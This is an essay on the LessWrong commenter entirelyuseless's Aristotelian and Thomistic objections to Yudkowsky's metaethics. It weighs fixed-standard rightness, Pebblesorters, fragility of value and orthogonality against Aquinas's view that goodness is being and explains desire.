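# entirelyuseless's Aristotelian and Thomistic critique of Yudkowsky's metaethics

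## Yudkowsky's account of right and wrong

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes claims like "stealing is wrong" true. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published a series of blog posts on what "right" and "should" refer to. LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009, now hosts them as the metaethics sequence. He argued that "right" refers to a fixed and very complicated standard that humans care about but many other possible minds would not.

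The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter entirelyuseless was one of the critics of this answer. He or she held that goodness is objective and explains why creatures desire what they do, a position that clearly resembles those of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. The main exchange took place around 2016, in the comments on a post by another user, Bound-Up, titled "An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics sequence in a single post". Comments from a second account, entirelyuseless2, also describe Yudkowsky's mistake as the idea that good and evil are arbitrary. The name and the views suggest that both accounts belonged to the same person.

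Readers have had trouble with Yudkowsky's position from the start. *Metaethics*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, records his worry that the sequence failed to convey its central point. Much of the criticism misses that point, so the position needs to be stated carefully before it is criticized.

### A fixed standard

Yudkowsky's main statement, *The Meaning of Right*, dates from late July 2008. It starts from an ordinary feature of moral reasoning, that the value of an outcome carries back to whatever causes it. If you ought to save a child from an oncoming train, and flipping a switch would stop the train, then you ought to flip the switch. If pulling a string flips the switch, you ought to pull the string.

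Yudkowsky imagines a simple planning program that works the same way, a machine for saving children's lives. It searches forward from its actions and labels every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and labels everything that leads there. The machine has a plan when the two sets of labels meet. For this machine, the label that plays the part of "should" stands for something short, namely that the child ends up alive.

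The human label stands for a far longer standard, which includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and whether there was justice. Nobody can write down the whole standard, because people use it constantly without being able to inspect it. Yudkowsky also includes in it the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. A person's present opinions therefore only approximate the standard, so a whole society can be mistaken about slavery and later find out that it was.

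Yudkowsky uses an analogy with arithmetic to explain how a standard like that can give moral claims something to be true of. Suppose your mind automatically perceived every group of objects by its remainder when divided by five, so that seventeen apples looked the same in this respect as two. The remainder isn't an extra physical ingredient that a physicist could find in the apples, but the remainder of seventeen is still two, and anyone who thinks otherwise is wrong. Yudkowsky takes rightness to be a property of this general sort, with a vast computation in place of the division.

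Yudkowsky illustrates the comparison with the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species in his story "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" whose passion is to sort pebbles into heaps of the correct size. An outsider can see that the correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. The Pebblesorters don't have this definition, so they argue about particular heaps and can get them wrong. For example, a heap of 91 pebbles seems correct until somebody notices that 91 is 7 times 13.

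Suppose a disease altered every Pebblesorter's brain and left them all devoted to heaps of 91. The number would still be composite, but the Pebblesorters would no longer care about primes. On Yudkowsky's view, humans relate to rightness roughly as the Pebblesorters relate to primality. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might go and kill them, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions, and killing would still not be right.

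### Why he denies being a relativist

A relativist can tell a similar story about human psychology, so it matters exactly where Yudkowsky parts company. He puts the difference in terms of functions. A two-place function needs two inputs before it gives a result, and "sexy" is plausibly a word of this kind, since one has to know who is doing the admiring as well as who is being admired. The relativist reads "right" in the same way:

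right(person or culture, action)

Yudkowsky reads it as a one-place function:

right(action)

On Yudkowsky's account, the meaning of "right" already includes the criterion for judging actions. The pill changes a person, but no person is among the criterion's inputs, so the verdict on killing stays the same. Philosophers would call "right", used this way, a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every hypothetical situation, including those where people would use the word differently.

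A human brain computes moral judgments, but Yudkowsky argued that this does not make them judgments about states of mind. In the comments under the August 2008 post *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, he distinguished a judgment that depends on a brain physically from one that cites a state of mind as its reason. A calculator needs working transistors to add 2 and 3, but the sum is not about transistors. The test is to imagine the state of mind changing and see whether the judgment changes with it. If he came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for him to choose the almond ice cream, so that choice is a matter of personal preference. If he came to prefer dead children to living ones, it still would not be right to leave the child on the tracks. In the same discussion he summed up his position as "real and objective, just not universal".

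Some commenters did not accept the summary. Roko counted roughly six billion different rightnesses, one for each person then alive. Richard gave the example of Bob, who says that abortion is wrong, and Sally, who says that it isn't. If Bob's "wrong" refers to Bob's standard and Sally's to Sally's, both statements may be true, and the two don't disagree. But they plainly do disagree, Richard argued, and a theory of morality has to explain how.

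The best reply available to Yudkowsky is that Bob and Sally share a standard and disagree about what it implies. Larry D'Anna, also commenting under Yudkowsky's post, offered a biological reason to expect this. The capacity to respond to moral arguments is a complex adaptation, he argued, and natural selection builds complex adaptations in much the same form throughout a species. This seems enough to account for many ordinary disagreements, but the theory then depends on an empirical assumption about how much human beings have in common. Richard's objection still stands wherever that assumption is false.

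In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky hopes for moral overlap among "neurologically intact humans" but does not promise it. In his example, three people find a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky holds that fairness is still a third of the pie each and need not be renegotiated to satisfy the psychopath, who doesn't care about fairness.

### No argument for every mind

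A paperclipper, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips, is a more extreme case than the psychopath. Yudkowsky thinks no moral argument would move it, however clever the argument or intelligent the agent. In his view, an argument changes a mind only if something in that mind already treats the premises as reasons, which is why, at the limit, no argument could make a rock moral. The range of possible minds is so wide that, for any given consideration, some minds will be indifferent to it.

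Many people find this disturbing because they hoped for a foundation for morality that didn't depend on human nature. Yudkowsky hoped for one too when he was young, but he now thinks the hope is confused. One of his arguments is against the sceptic who claims to know nothing about morality. He asks how such a sceptic knows that morality doesn't consist in doing whatever Emperor Ming says. The sceptic rejects the suggestion at once, and in doing so relies on some grasp of what morality is. Even if an authoritative voice from the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, each listener would still have to use the values they already had to decide whether to obey.

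This also gives Yudkowsky a reply to G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore observed that whatever natural property a philosopher proposes as the meaning of "good", a person can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Philosophers usually conclude that goodness must be something further. Yudkowsky argues that "good" and "that big computation" refer to the same thing in different ways, and that the question feels open because no one can spell the computation out. On his view, if someone could, the question would be like asking why 4 equals 4. This explanation is plausible, but it only shows why the question would feel open if he were right, not that he is right.

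### Bound-Up's elves

Bound-Up retold this for readers without the background, replacing the Pebblesorters with elves. The elves care about the "Christmas spirit", which has to do with eggnog and the like, and they find the thought of giving food to millions of starving children merely odd. They aren't attempting morality, so they hold no rival opinion about it. Bound-Up coined the verb "spiritould" as their counterpart to "should". Humans and elves can agree on every fact, including that one should feed the children and that one spiritould drink the eggnog, but only the first moves humans and only the second moves elves.

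One commenter offered a compact formula for the idea. Let V be a function that takes a kind of creature and an individual. Fill in only the first place and the results are:

- V(Humans, _) = morality
- V(Elves, _) = Christmas spirit
- V(Pebblesorters, _) = primality

If Alice's own values, V(Humans, Alice), differ from V(Humans, _), then Alice is acting immorally, but this does not make morality subjective. Bound-Up accepted most of this but disputed the commenter's claim that morality is there because of evolution. In Bound-Up's view, evolution explains only why beings who care about morality exist, and an act would be moral whether or not they existed, just as 7 would be prime in a universe with nobody to count.

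Bound-Up's retelling goes further than the original in claiming that all humans have the same "morality equation" from birth, so ancient Romans would have turned against slavery had they properly understood what modern people know. A commenter called the historical claim preposterous because Romans knew well what slavery was like. Many were freed slaves or the descendants of slaves, and soldiers ran a real risk of capture and enslavement. Bound-Up conceded having offered no evidence, described the theory as closer to a definition than a derivation, and allowed that people have only about the same equation. The Roman example weakens the claim that better information would lead everyone to agree much more than it weakens the claim that "right" names a fixed standard, since such a standard could exist even if half of humanity had never cared about it.

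### Fragile values and orthogonal goals

Yudkowsky developed this account because he wanted to know how to build an artificial intelligence that would do what is right. If rightness is a long list with no simple principle behind it, a builder could easily leave something off. In "Value is Fragile", from January 2009, he argued for the fragility of value, the thesis that a future shaped by goals lacking even one part of human values could lose nearly all its worth.

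His example is boredom. He imagines minds that have every human value except that one, and the power to remake the universe. They would put some effort into finding the best possible experience, then stop looking, because more searching would use up resources they could put into having that experience again. They would repeat it across all the matter they could reach. Yudkowsky adds a variant in which each repetition feels thrilling and new to these minds, although nothing new happens. He also considers the loss of conscious experience, which would leave a universe full of real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether this is possible.

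Yudkowsky thinks that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. He also does not require exact copies of human beings. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value, and he adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few, humans might want to be friends with it. He judges worth by human standards throughout, although the minds without boredom would regard their own universe as a complete success.

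Fragility is different from the orthogonality thesis, though people often confuse them. The orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article Yudkowsky wrote with other editors, also gives a strong form, which says that pursuing a strange goal involves no special difficulty beyond that of achieving it. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, humans could easily work out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without the payment. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the claim that such agents can exist is much weaker than the claim that they are likely, and that discussions of the thesis tend to slide from the first to the second.

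Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the results. Fragility is a judgment about which outcomes are good. A person could accept either thesis without the other. They could think that intelligent paperclippers are possible but that many strange futures would be worth having, or that losing boredom would ruin everything but that any sufficiently intelligent mind would develop the capacity for it. Yudkowsky accepts both theses, and also that no argument moves every mind. He therefore doesn't expect an AI's intelligence to make up for a gap in its goals, since the AI could understand exactly what humans had wanted and go on as before.

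Yudkowsky says humans came to care about happiness and justice because natural selection shaped their ancestors that way, more or less by accident. He can also say what is good about happiness and justice, but his answer comes from inside the human standard, and he thinks it cannot come from anywhere else. A Pebblesorter could give both kinds of answer about prime heaps. Manon de Gaillande noticed the symmetry as early as 2008, commenting under Yudkowsky's post that his reassurances would work equally well on a paperclip maximizer that had begun to wonder about morality. Another LessWrong commenter granted that "right" is a rigid designator but still suspected chauvinism, because human morality is one highly specific computation among many that Yudkowsky could have singled out. In entirelyuseless's view, this made human values arbitrary, and Yudkowsky still had to explain why humans care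 about this standard and not another, in a way that connected the caring with the goodness of the things cared about.

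## Goodness as the explanation of desire

In the comments under Bound-Up's post, entirelyuseless offered a theory of the meaning of "good" that would supply this connection. It starts from ordinary desires such as hunger and ends with the claim that reality is fundamentally good.

### What the things we want have in common

According to entirelyuseless, a desire is first of all a tendency to do something, and the feeling that comes with it is secondary. People get the idea of desire from certain feelings, but a feeling counts as a desire because of what people tend to do when they have it, not because of how it feels. Hungry people tend to find food and eat it, and because they notice this, they call the feeling a desire for food. If people with the same sensation had regularly gone to bed instead, they would presumably have called it tiredness.

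Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built much of Aristotle's philosophy into Christian thought, had a similar idea of desire. In his *Summa Theologica* he describes appetite as "a kind of movement towards a thing". Neither definition mentions a mind, so both allow for something like desire in plants and stones.

People tend towards many different things, and entirelyuseless thought they naturally assume that those things share something that explains all the tendencies. On this account, "good" is the name for whatever they share. The word "dog" works the same way, applying to anything that has what normal examples of dogs have in common. Convention settles which animals serve as the examples, but what they have in common is a matter of fact, and agreeing to call cats "dogs" would not remove the difference between them. People make more mistakes about what is good than about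 what is a dog, so one has to leave out the things they mistakenly call good.

One commenter doubted that every meaningful word picks out an objective feature. Only social convention makes a banknote money or a person a senator. entirelyuseless answered that certain people have objectively won elections. That is true, but it is a fact about how other people have treated them. If "good" worked like "senator", the common feature of good things might be that people want them, which is the view entirelyuseless was trying to refute.

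entirelyuseless attributed that view to Yudkowsky. On this reading, Yudkowsky thinks that good things share only the fact that people desire them, and that nothing explains the desires except contingent facts about individuals and about human evolution. entirelyuseless called this "the exact point where I disagree with Eliezer". People already know that they want food and friendship. They want to know why they want these and not other things, and they hope the answer is that these are good. That answer would be empty if "good" only meant "desired".

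The reading isn't quite fair, since Yudkowsky's fixed standard doesn't change with people's desires. But the complaint still applies, because his only explanation of why humans have that standard and not the Pebblesorters' is natural selection.

The idea that goodness is what draws things towards it is very old. Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that every art, inquiry and action seems to aim at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, and strategy at victory. He also approves the saying that the good is "that at which all things aim". Readers have often noticed that this doesn't follow, because every action could aim at some good without all actions aiming at one thing, goodness, just as every letter has an address but no single address receives all letters.

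entirelyuseless made a similar assumption and was open about it, describing it as how the human mind works, rightly or wrongly, and then trying to show that it works rightly. Aristotle was more cautious. Later in the same book, arguing against Plato, he denies that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good because of some single element they share. On this point entirelyuseless is closer to Plato than to Aristotle.

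### From rocks to reality

To find the common element, entirelyuseless moved from desires to tendencies in general. Things tend to exist, and existing things tend to go on existing. A rock lasts because of its structure, which is part of its reality. entirelyuseless concluded that "the thing that explains why things tend to do things is reality itself". On this view, the most important thing about the word "good" is that it names what explains tendencies, so reality is fundamentally good.

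In a separate comment, entirelyuseless listed some features that tendencies share. Tendencies are consistent, since a rock that fell only occasionally, in no particular direction, would have no tendency to fall. They also preserve something, as inertia preserves a body's motion. The things people desire would then have properties in common besides being desired, and entirelyuseless held that being good means having such properties.

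Aquinas reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In the English translation of *The Summa Theologica* (1947), he argues that to be good is to be in some way desirable, and that everything desires its own perfection. He adds that a thing is perfect so far as it is actual, and that existence is what makes things actual. He concludes that goodness and being "are really the same, and differ only in idea". "Actual" here contrasts with "potential". A bean, for example, is actually a bean and potentially a plant. The remark by entirelyuseless2 that good and evil "have something to do with what is and what can be" seems to echo this distinction, though the comment doesn't mention Aquinas.

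Aquinas's argument relies heavily on the idea of perfection, which has no clear counterpart in entirelyuseless's. For Aquinas, a thing that merely exists is good only in a relative sense, so far as it has being. It is good without qualification when it also has the perfection it ought to have, which for a human being includes virtue. A cruel man exists as fully as a kind one, so his existence does not make him a good man. entirelyuseless inferred from the goodness of reality that "actually existing species will have fundamentally good values". That conclusion doesn't follow from Aquinas's thesis alone, because a species might exist and still lack something it ought to have.

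### The guise of the good

A related claim in philosophy, known as "the guise of the good", is that an agent can desire, intend or do only what the agent perceives as good. Willows (2022), in *Good, Actually*, illustrates its appeal with a person about to sell their last cow for a handful of beans. The seller might explain that they like beans, that these beans are magic, or that the trader made threats. But if the seller hates beans, expects to be worse off and has no wish to sell, onlookers will start to wonder whether the seller has been hypnotised.

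Modern critics treat the thesis as a psychological claim and find exceptions to it. Michael Stocker pointed to people who want to harm themselves or others. J. David Velleman argued that to desire a thing is to treat it as if it were good, which doesn't require judging that it is. Willows replies that for Aristotle and Aquinas the thesis was primarily metaphysical, and that they applied it to plants, planets and internal organs. They thought that every change is directed towards making something potential actual, and that actuality and goodness are the same, so every change is directed towards something good. Human beings are a special case because they set their own ends and can mistake an apparent good for a real one.

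entirelyuseless's argument resembles this metaphysical version, since it explains human desire by something already present in rocks. Velleman's objection therefore misses it, because it makes no claim about what people judge when they want something. It is also more modest. entirelyuseless said only that good things generally result in desire and that people sometimes desire bad things by mistake, whereas Aquinas held that even a mistaken person desires what they desire as something good.

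In Willows's account of the Aristotelian world, things strain towards the full development of their natures, as a seed does when it grows into a plant. entirelyuseless's rock, by contrast, only stays what it already is. The rock is therefore a poor model for the desires that matter most in ethics, since someone who wants to become wiser or braver wants to change.

### Is it a tautology?

A commenter asked whether "reality is fundamentally good" was just a tautology, equivalent to saying that the desires of sentient beings are the desires of sentient beings. "Sort of, but not quite," entirelyuseless replied. If a tautology is a sentence whose subject and predicate mean the same thing, then "red is red" is a tautology but "two is even" isn't, because "two" and "even" have different meanings. "Reality" and "good" also have different meanings.

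entirelyuseless also argued that any true statement of what reality fundamentally is will come close to being a tautology, because being real and being that way would have to be deeply intertwined. "Reality is fundamentally blue" is nothing like a tautology, but it is also false.

Aquinas considers much the same worry. He opens Question 21 of *De Veritate* by asking whether good adds anything to being. In the *Summa* he answers that it adds only the aspect of desirability and perfection. "Good" and "being" apply to the same things, but calling those things good presents them as worth wanting.

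This shows that the claim is not trivial, but it gives no reason to think the claim is true. The subject and predicate of "two is odd" also differ in meaning, and that sentence is false. Anyone who doubts that two is even can check by dividing it by two and finding no remainder. The only comparable check for "reality is good" is the argument about tendencies, so the case for the claim depends on whether that argument works.

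### From "explains a tendency" to "is good"

The argument uses different kinds of explanation for bread and rocks. People who say they want bread because it is good explain their desire by something about the bread, but entirelyuseless explains why a rock lasts by something about the rock, which is the thing that has the tendency. A matching explanation of hunger would describe the human body and the ancestors who survived because they looked for food. Yudkowsky accepts all of that, and none of it attributes goodness to bread.

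Aquinas associated being with the formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, and goodness with the final cause, the end a thing tends towards. A rock's structure is a formal cause. By Aquinas's classification, then, entirelyuseless has explained the rock's persistence by its being and has not yet said anything about its goodness.

Another of entirelyuseless's comments closes part of the gap with the formula "Good would be what tends to cause tendencies towards itself." The rock satisfies it, because its existence now causes a tendency towards its existence later. This is probably the strongest form of the argument, but it is hard to extend beyond persistence. Sailors who have run out of bread still get hungry, and the bread isn't causing their hunger. The formula also counts too much as good, since heroin causes strong tendencies towards heroin. entirelyuseless could reply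 that an addict's craving comes from a mistake or bad circumstances, whereas a fundamental desire is rooted in the creature's nature. But that reply relies on the idea of a nature, rather than the formula, to separate good from bad.

A commenter made a simpler objection, that entirelyuseless had cause and effect backwards, and perhaps things count as good only because people desire them. Facts about rocks don't settle which view is right. "Why do I want this?" can be a request for a cause or for a justification, and entirelyuseless wanted one answer to serve as both. The structure of a smallpox virus explains why it tends to multiply, but doesn't justify its multiplying. A Thomist could reply that multiplying is good for the virus and bad for the patient. That reply is coherent, but it makes "reality is good" a much weaker claim than it sounds.

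Another commenter objected that in H. P. Lovecraft's fictional universe, which has the mindless god Azathoth at its centre, entirelyuseless's reasoning would make anyone an apologist for Azathoth. The objection is serious because the argument relies only on the premise that things exist and behave consistently, which would also be true in many horrible universes. entirelyuseless could accept this and say that even there, whatever exists is good so far as it exists. But then we could infer very little from the goodness of reality about whether the creatures in it want anything worth having.

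entirelyuseless also argued from the other side. The biologist Richard Dawkins had written that the universe looks just as we should expect if it is fundamentally indifferent. entirelyuseless disagreed, because in an indifferent universe things would have no tendencies at all and everything would be random. This uses "indifferent" in an unusual sense. Dawkins meant that nature takes no account of anyone's welfare, and a law of gravity that treats saints and murderers alike is indifferent in exactly that way while being perfectly regular. Randomness doesn't rule out tendencies either. Gas molecules moving at random will spread out to fill a room, and they do so very reliably.

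### Rust and decay

Things also tend to decay, as when rocks weather and animals die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* mentions a "general winding-down" of the universe in discussing whether evil might have an impersonal source. If the structure of iron explains why a blade lasts for years, it also helps explain why the blade rusts. By entirelyuseless's reasoning, the rusting then has as strong a claim to being good as the lasting.

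The Thomist answer is that evil is the lack of some being that a thing ought to have, and not a kind of reality. Aquinas's example is an eye, which is bad because it lacks the power to see well. He says that even someone who wants not to exist wants this only to be rid of an evil, which is evil because it takes away some form of being the person can't bear to lose. In a passage Willows quotes, Aquinas adds that evil arises apart from the agent's intention, because whatever acts tends towards some actuality. Applied to the blade, this would mean that iron and oxygen tend towards forming iron oxide, which is as real as iron, and the loss of the blade is a side effect. entirelyuseless allowed for something similar by saying that tendencies always preserve something, though not necessarily all of the thing that has the tendency.

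This shows that decay is compatible with every tendency being towards some kind of being, but it doesn't show which tendencies are good. To call rust a lack, one must already know what a blade ought to be. Aquinas thinks a thing's nature settles what it ought to be, but that nature can't just be what usually happens. Hardly any acorns become trees, yet Thomists still say that an acorn tends towards being an oak, so by "tendency" they mean something other than frequency. entirelyuseless seems to have meant roughly what a thing generally does, which would imply that acorns tend to rot.

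Saying that something is always preserved doesn't help either. Energy is conserved when a library burns, just as it was when the books were written. Conservation is a feature of every physical process, so it can't explain why people want some outcomes and avoid others, which is what entirelyuseless had introduced goodness to explain.

### Yudkowsky against final causes

Yudkowsky had criticised this style of explanation in an August 2008 essay, "Three Fallacies of Teleology". Teleology is explanation by ends, and its classic form is Aristotle's final cause, the end for the sake of which something exists or acts. Oliver, in *Aquinas and Aristotle’s Teleology*, gives two everyday examples: a person goes to the grocery store in order to buy food, and the heart beats in order to pump blood. Yudkowsky argued that such explanations encourage people to treat a later event as the cause of an earlier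 one, as if future chewing made teeth grow. He argued that they also encourage people to imagine that a process like natural selection chooses as a human would, and to see purpose as a property of an object rather than as a matter of some agent wanting certain results.

The rock example avoids the objection about backward causation, because the rock's structure exists before the persistence it explains. But the objection is a problem for the claim that good things cause tendencies towards themselves, since the dinner someone will eat tonight can't cause this afternoon's hunger. The thought of dinner can, and so can an evolutionary history in which animals that looked for food left more descendants, but these are ordinary causes, and the second is Yudkowsky's own explanation.

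Feser (2009), a Thomist philosopher, answers that the complaint assumes every cause must come before its effect, whereas a final cause is by definition one that in a sense follows its effect. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Della Rocca, he adds that final causes make perfect sense as the intentions of an agent. On this view, the oak can help explain the acorn because the oak exists as an idea in the mind of God. This is close to Aquinas's Fifth Way, his argument for God's existence from the purposes in nature. It solves the timing problem only for people who accept a divine mind, and entirelyuseless presented the argument from tendencies without mentioning God.

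The charge of treating nature as if it were human is weaker, because entirelyuseless described human wishes as one kind of tendency among others and didn't attribute them to rocks. Likewise, entirelyuseless2 allowed talk of gravity preferring things to be lower down only as a metaphor.

Yudkowsky's objection to purposes inherent in objects is much harder for entirelyuseless to avoid. Unless lasting is in some sense an end for the rock, calling its continued existence good only means that it continues to exist. Aristotle believed that natural things such as plants and animals have ends of their own, and Aquinas believed that God directs them to those ends. entirelyuseless needed some claim of this kind, but the structure of a rock doesn't support one.

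## Whether values are arbitrary or fragile

Animals suit entirelyuseless's argument better than rocks do, because animals have desires, and the history of those desires might explain why they have them and not others. Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky was about what that history explains.

### The charge

On entirelyuseless's reading, Yudkowsky believes that human values are "intrinsically arbitrary". On this view, people "might have happened to value some other random set" of things, and they would then have called that set "right". Values are arbitrary in this sense if nothing about goodness explains why a creature has those values and not others. entirelyuseless thought instead that people value what is good for them, and that what is good for them is an objective fact about how human nature relates to the world.

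In the same comment, entirelyuseless admitted that Yudkowsky would not accept this description. Yudkowsky had already rejected the word "arbitrary" in 2008. He wrote that human morality is not arbitrary like a roll of dice, or like a rule for which people expect a justification and find none. He added that differently built minds might each apply their own version of the label "arbitrary" to different things without disagreeing with one another.

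That is a good answer to someone who thinks human values lack justification, but entirelyuseless wanted to know why humans have these values in the first place. The description is fairly accurate on that question, since Yudkowsky does think humans acquired them more or less by accident. He would only add that creatures who used "right" for some other standard would not have been talking about rightness.

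### Drinking poison

A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky could believe human values were arbitrary, because the belief would be "demonstrably false". Human values may occupy a tiny part of the space of possible values, and some are surely historical accidents, but they also contain many useful rules of thumb because evolution shaped them. The commenter wrote that no human can value drinking poison. This is literally untrue, since some people poison themselves on purpose. The commenter presumably meant that no population could have evolved to want poison the way people want food, which is surely right.

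entirelyuseless accepted the point but didn't think it settled anything. Both sides agree that some values cannot evolve. On entirelyuseless's reading, Yudkowsky treats this too as an accident, because "it just happens that things cannot evolve in other ways". entirelyuseless held instead that a desire to kill oneself cannot evolve because killing oneself is bad.

"Accident" is a poor word for Yudkowsky's side of the dispute. On any planet where offspring inherit their parents' traits and dead animals don't breed, a species inclined to suicide will die out. This is about as close to a necessary truth as biology gets, and it doesn't depend on goodness.

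entirelyuseless may not have regarded the two explanations as rivals. Another commenter asked about a being whose fundamental desire was to eliminate anyone who valued the fulfilment of others' fundamental desires. entirelyuseless replied that no being could normally have such a desire as a fundamental one. The reason should be obvious "if you consider the matter physically", but from entirelyuseless's point of view the desire could not evolve "precisely because it is an evil desire". Aristotle explained animals in a similar double way, though entirelyuseless didn't draw the comparison. For him, a full account of teeth includes both the process that grows them and the chewing they are for.

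The explanation by goodness should add something to the explanation by natural selection. One test is behaviour that natural selection favours but that seems bad. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills his predecessor's cubs, which makes their mothers ready to breed again sooner. The male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating, and she often eats him, but he fathers more young that way. entirelyuseless could say that these things are good for lions and redbacks, but then "it cannot evolve because it is bad" excludes only what natural selection already excludes. If some of this behaviour is bad, then being bad doesn't stop a thing from evolving.

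### An animal that wants only to die

entirelyuseless's main example was an animal that values nothing but killing itself. There is no contradiction in the idea, and the animal's values would be perfectly consistent. But it would kill itself at the first opportunity, most likely before it had any young, so evolution could never produce a species of such animals.

entirelyuseless concluded that the animal's values are not a morality. In entirelyuseless's usage, a morality is a set of values that a real intelligent being could have while continuing to exist in the real world. This lets in other species, which Yudkowsky's usage does not, and it leaves out many sets of values that are merely consistent. entirelyuseless also thought that reserving the word "morality" for human values was an indirect way of promoting the view that they are arbitrary.

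The example excludes little besides values that destroy their owners too early. The Pebblesorters could keep caring about prime heaps for millions of years, so long as they also ate and raised young. Human values could therefore be arbitrary within very wide limits, even if the limits themselves are not arbitrary.

entirelyuseless conceded that someone might make the suicidal animal artificially, but replied that it would "just kill itself and then it will not exist". That is true of one animal, but not of a kind of thing that people keep making. A guided missile destroys itself whenever it works as intended, and factories have produced missiles since the 1940s. The concession matters because Yudkowsky was worried about artificial minds, whose goals might never have had to pass the test of natural selection. And a paperclipper would pass this particular test anyway, since it has no wish to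 die while there are paperclips to make.

### Survival and knowledge

entirelyuseless used the example to explain the formula that the good tends to cause tendencies towards itself. Animals that try to stay alive are more likely to live long enough to have young, and the young inherit the same inclination. Survival therefore leads to more creatures that tend towards survival. With knowledge the process takes longer. A creature that finds out where the water is and which berries are poisonous does better than one that doesn't, so an interest in finding things out spreads.

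According to entirelyuseless, intelligent creatures value both survival and knowledge in all realistic conditions, so both are good for all of them. Other things can be good too, if they are consistent with survival. Different kinds of creatures also survive and gain knowledge in different ways, so different particular things are good for them.

None of this means that survival is worth sacrificing everything else for. entirelyuseless2 accused Yudkowsky of an "excessive personal preference for life", citing his expectation that on full reflection he would accept the trades offered in a puzzle called the lifespan dilemma. Each trade slightly lowers your chance of surviving the next hour, but gives you an enormously longer life if you do survive. Every trade looks worth taking, but if you take them all, you will almost certainly die within the hour. entirelyuseless2 thought the same excess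 led Yudkowsky to conclude, mistakenly, that living forever is important.

Aquinas has a similar list of universal goods, although entirelyuseless didn't cite it. In the part of the *Summa* on law, he says the first precept of natural law is to pursue good and avoid evil. The other precepts follow from natural inclinations, because reason grasps whatever humans are naturally inclined towards as good. Humans share with every substance an inclination to preserve their own existence, and with other animals an inclination to mate and raise their young. As rational beings, they are also inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and avoid offending the people they live among.

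Aquinas and entirelyuseless both list survival and knowledge as goods, but entirelyuseless leaves out offspring and society. This is probably because entirelyuseless wanted goods that hold for every intelligent creature, and not every possible one raises young or lives with others. The shorter list is a weaker basis for morality, because most of what people call morality concerns how to treat others, and a desire to survive and learn gives little reason to be kind.

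The explanations differ as well. For entirelyuseless, survival is good because the desire for it perpetuates itself. Aquinas instead thinks creatures are inclined towards survival because of their nature, which God directs towards its proper ends. entirelyuseless's formula doesn't require God, but it counts some strange things as good.

### Memes and empty definitions

A commenter pointed out that "any virulently self-reproducing meme" would fit the formula too. A meme, in Dawkins's sense, is a piece of culture that spreads when people copy it. For example, a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain causes people to send more chain letters. entirelyuseless answered that the objection was partly true and partly false, but said that discussing it would take a long time and did not pursue it.

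One possible reply is that chain letters work by fooling people, so the desire to send them comes from a mistake and isn't fundamental. That reply is harder to make about other cases, such as foot-binding. For centuries many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, partly because other families did and a girl with unbound feet might struggle to find a husband. A mother who feared this wasn't necessarily mistaken. The custom created the conditions that kept it going, and families could practise it and survive, yet it crippled generations of women. entirelyuseless could blame the custom on bad circumstances, but would then need a way to recognise them, which the formula doesn't provide.

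Another objection was that the theory is empty. entirelyuseless had granted that people value some particular things that are bad for them, but held that whatever they value fundamentally is good for them. A commenter replied that this is circular, since entirelyuseless was defining the good by people's fundamental values and then calling those same values good for people. To avoid the circularity, "good for them" would have to mean something like "helps them survive". But then what is good depends on whose survival counts, since fighting for the tribe risks one's own life and dodging the draft puts the tribe at risk.

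The commenter thought real-world ethics already favoured the group, since people everywhere rank bravery above cowardice and generosity above meanness. This suggests that communities instil morality in individuals for the community's sake. The theory is substantial, but very different from entirelyuseless's.

Someone asked why the charge of emptiness wouldn't apply to almost every definition. If a dictionary defines a cat as a small, soft-furred domestic animal that eats meat and can draw in its claws, a critic could complain that this only says that a cat is a cat. But a person who had never seen a cat could use the fur and claws to identify one, whereas "good for them" doesn't help a person identify what is good for people unless they already know.

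entirelyuseless's own defence was a question. If people can fundamentally value things that are bad for them, "how are they supposed to find out that those things are bad for them?" Yudkowsky would agree with part of this, since he thinks people can only judge their values by using the values they have. Still, the question only raises a doubt about what people could discover. It doesn't follow that there is nothing to discover.

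entirelyuseless addressed the tribe by saying that an act is morally good when it is good for the agent, all factors considered, and that benefit to the community is one of those factors. The commenter then asked whether it would be good to save oneself by sacrificing Smith, whose survival is just as good as one's own. entirelyuseless said that it would depend on the situation, which may be true but leaves open how much Smith's life should count.

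Aquinas gives a more definite answer elsewhere in the *Summa*, where he argues that a part naturally puts the good of the whole before its own. A hand goes up without deliberation to protect the body from a blow, and a good citizen will risk death for the commonwealth. On this view a person's good depends on the good of the community, so the choice between them is less stark than the commenter supposed. But the argument assumes that people belong to communities much as hands belong to bodies, and a soldier drafted into an unjust war has good reason to doubt that.

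### Would shared goods make value less fragile?

If survival and knowledge are good for every intelligent creature, then perhaps a future without human values would not lose nearly all its worth, the loss Yudkowsky warns of in "Value is Fragile". This is an inference, since entirelyuseless did not discuss that essay in the comments under Bound-Up's post. entirelyuseless came closest there by calling the hope of optimising the universe for human values "a perverse idea in the first place".

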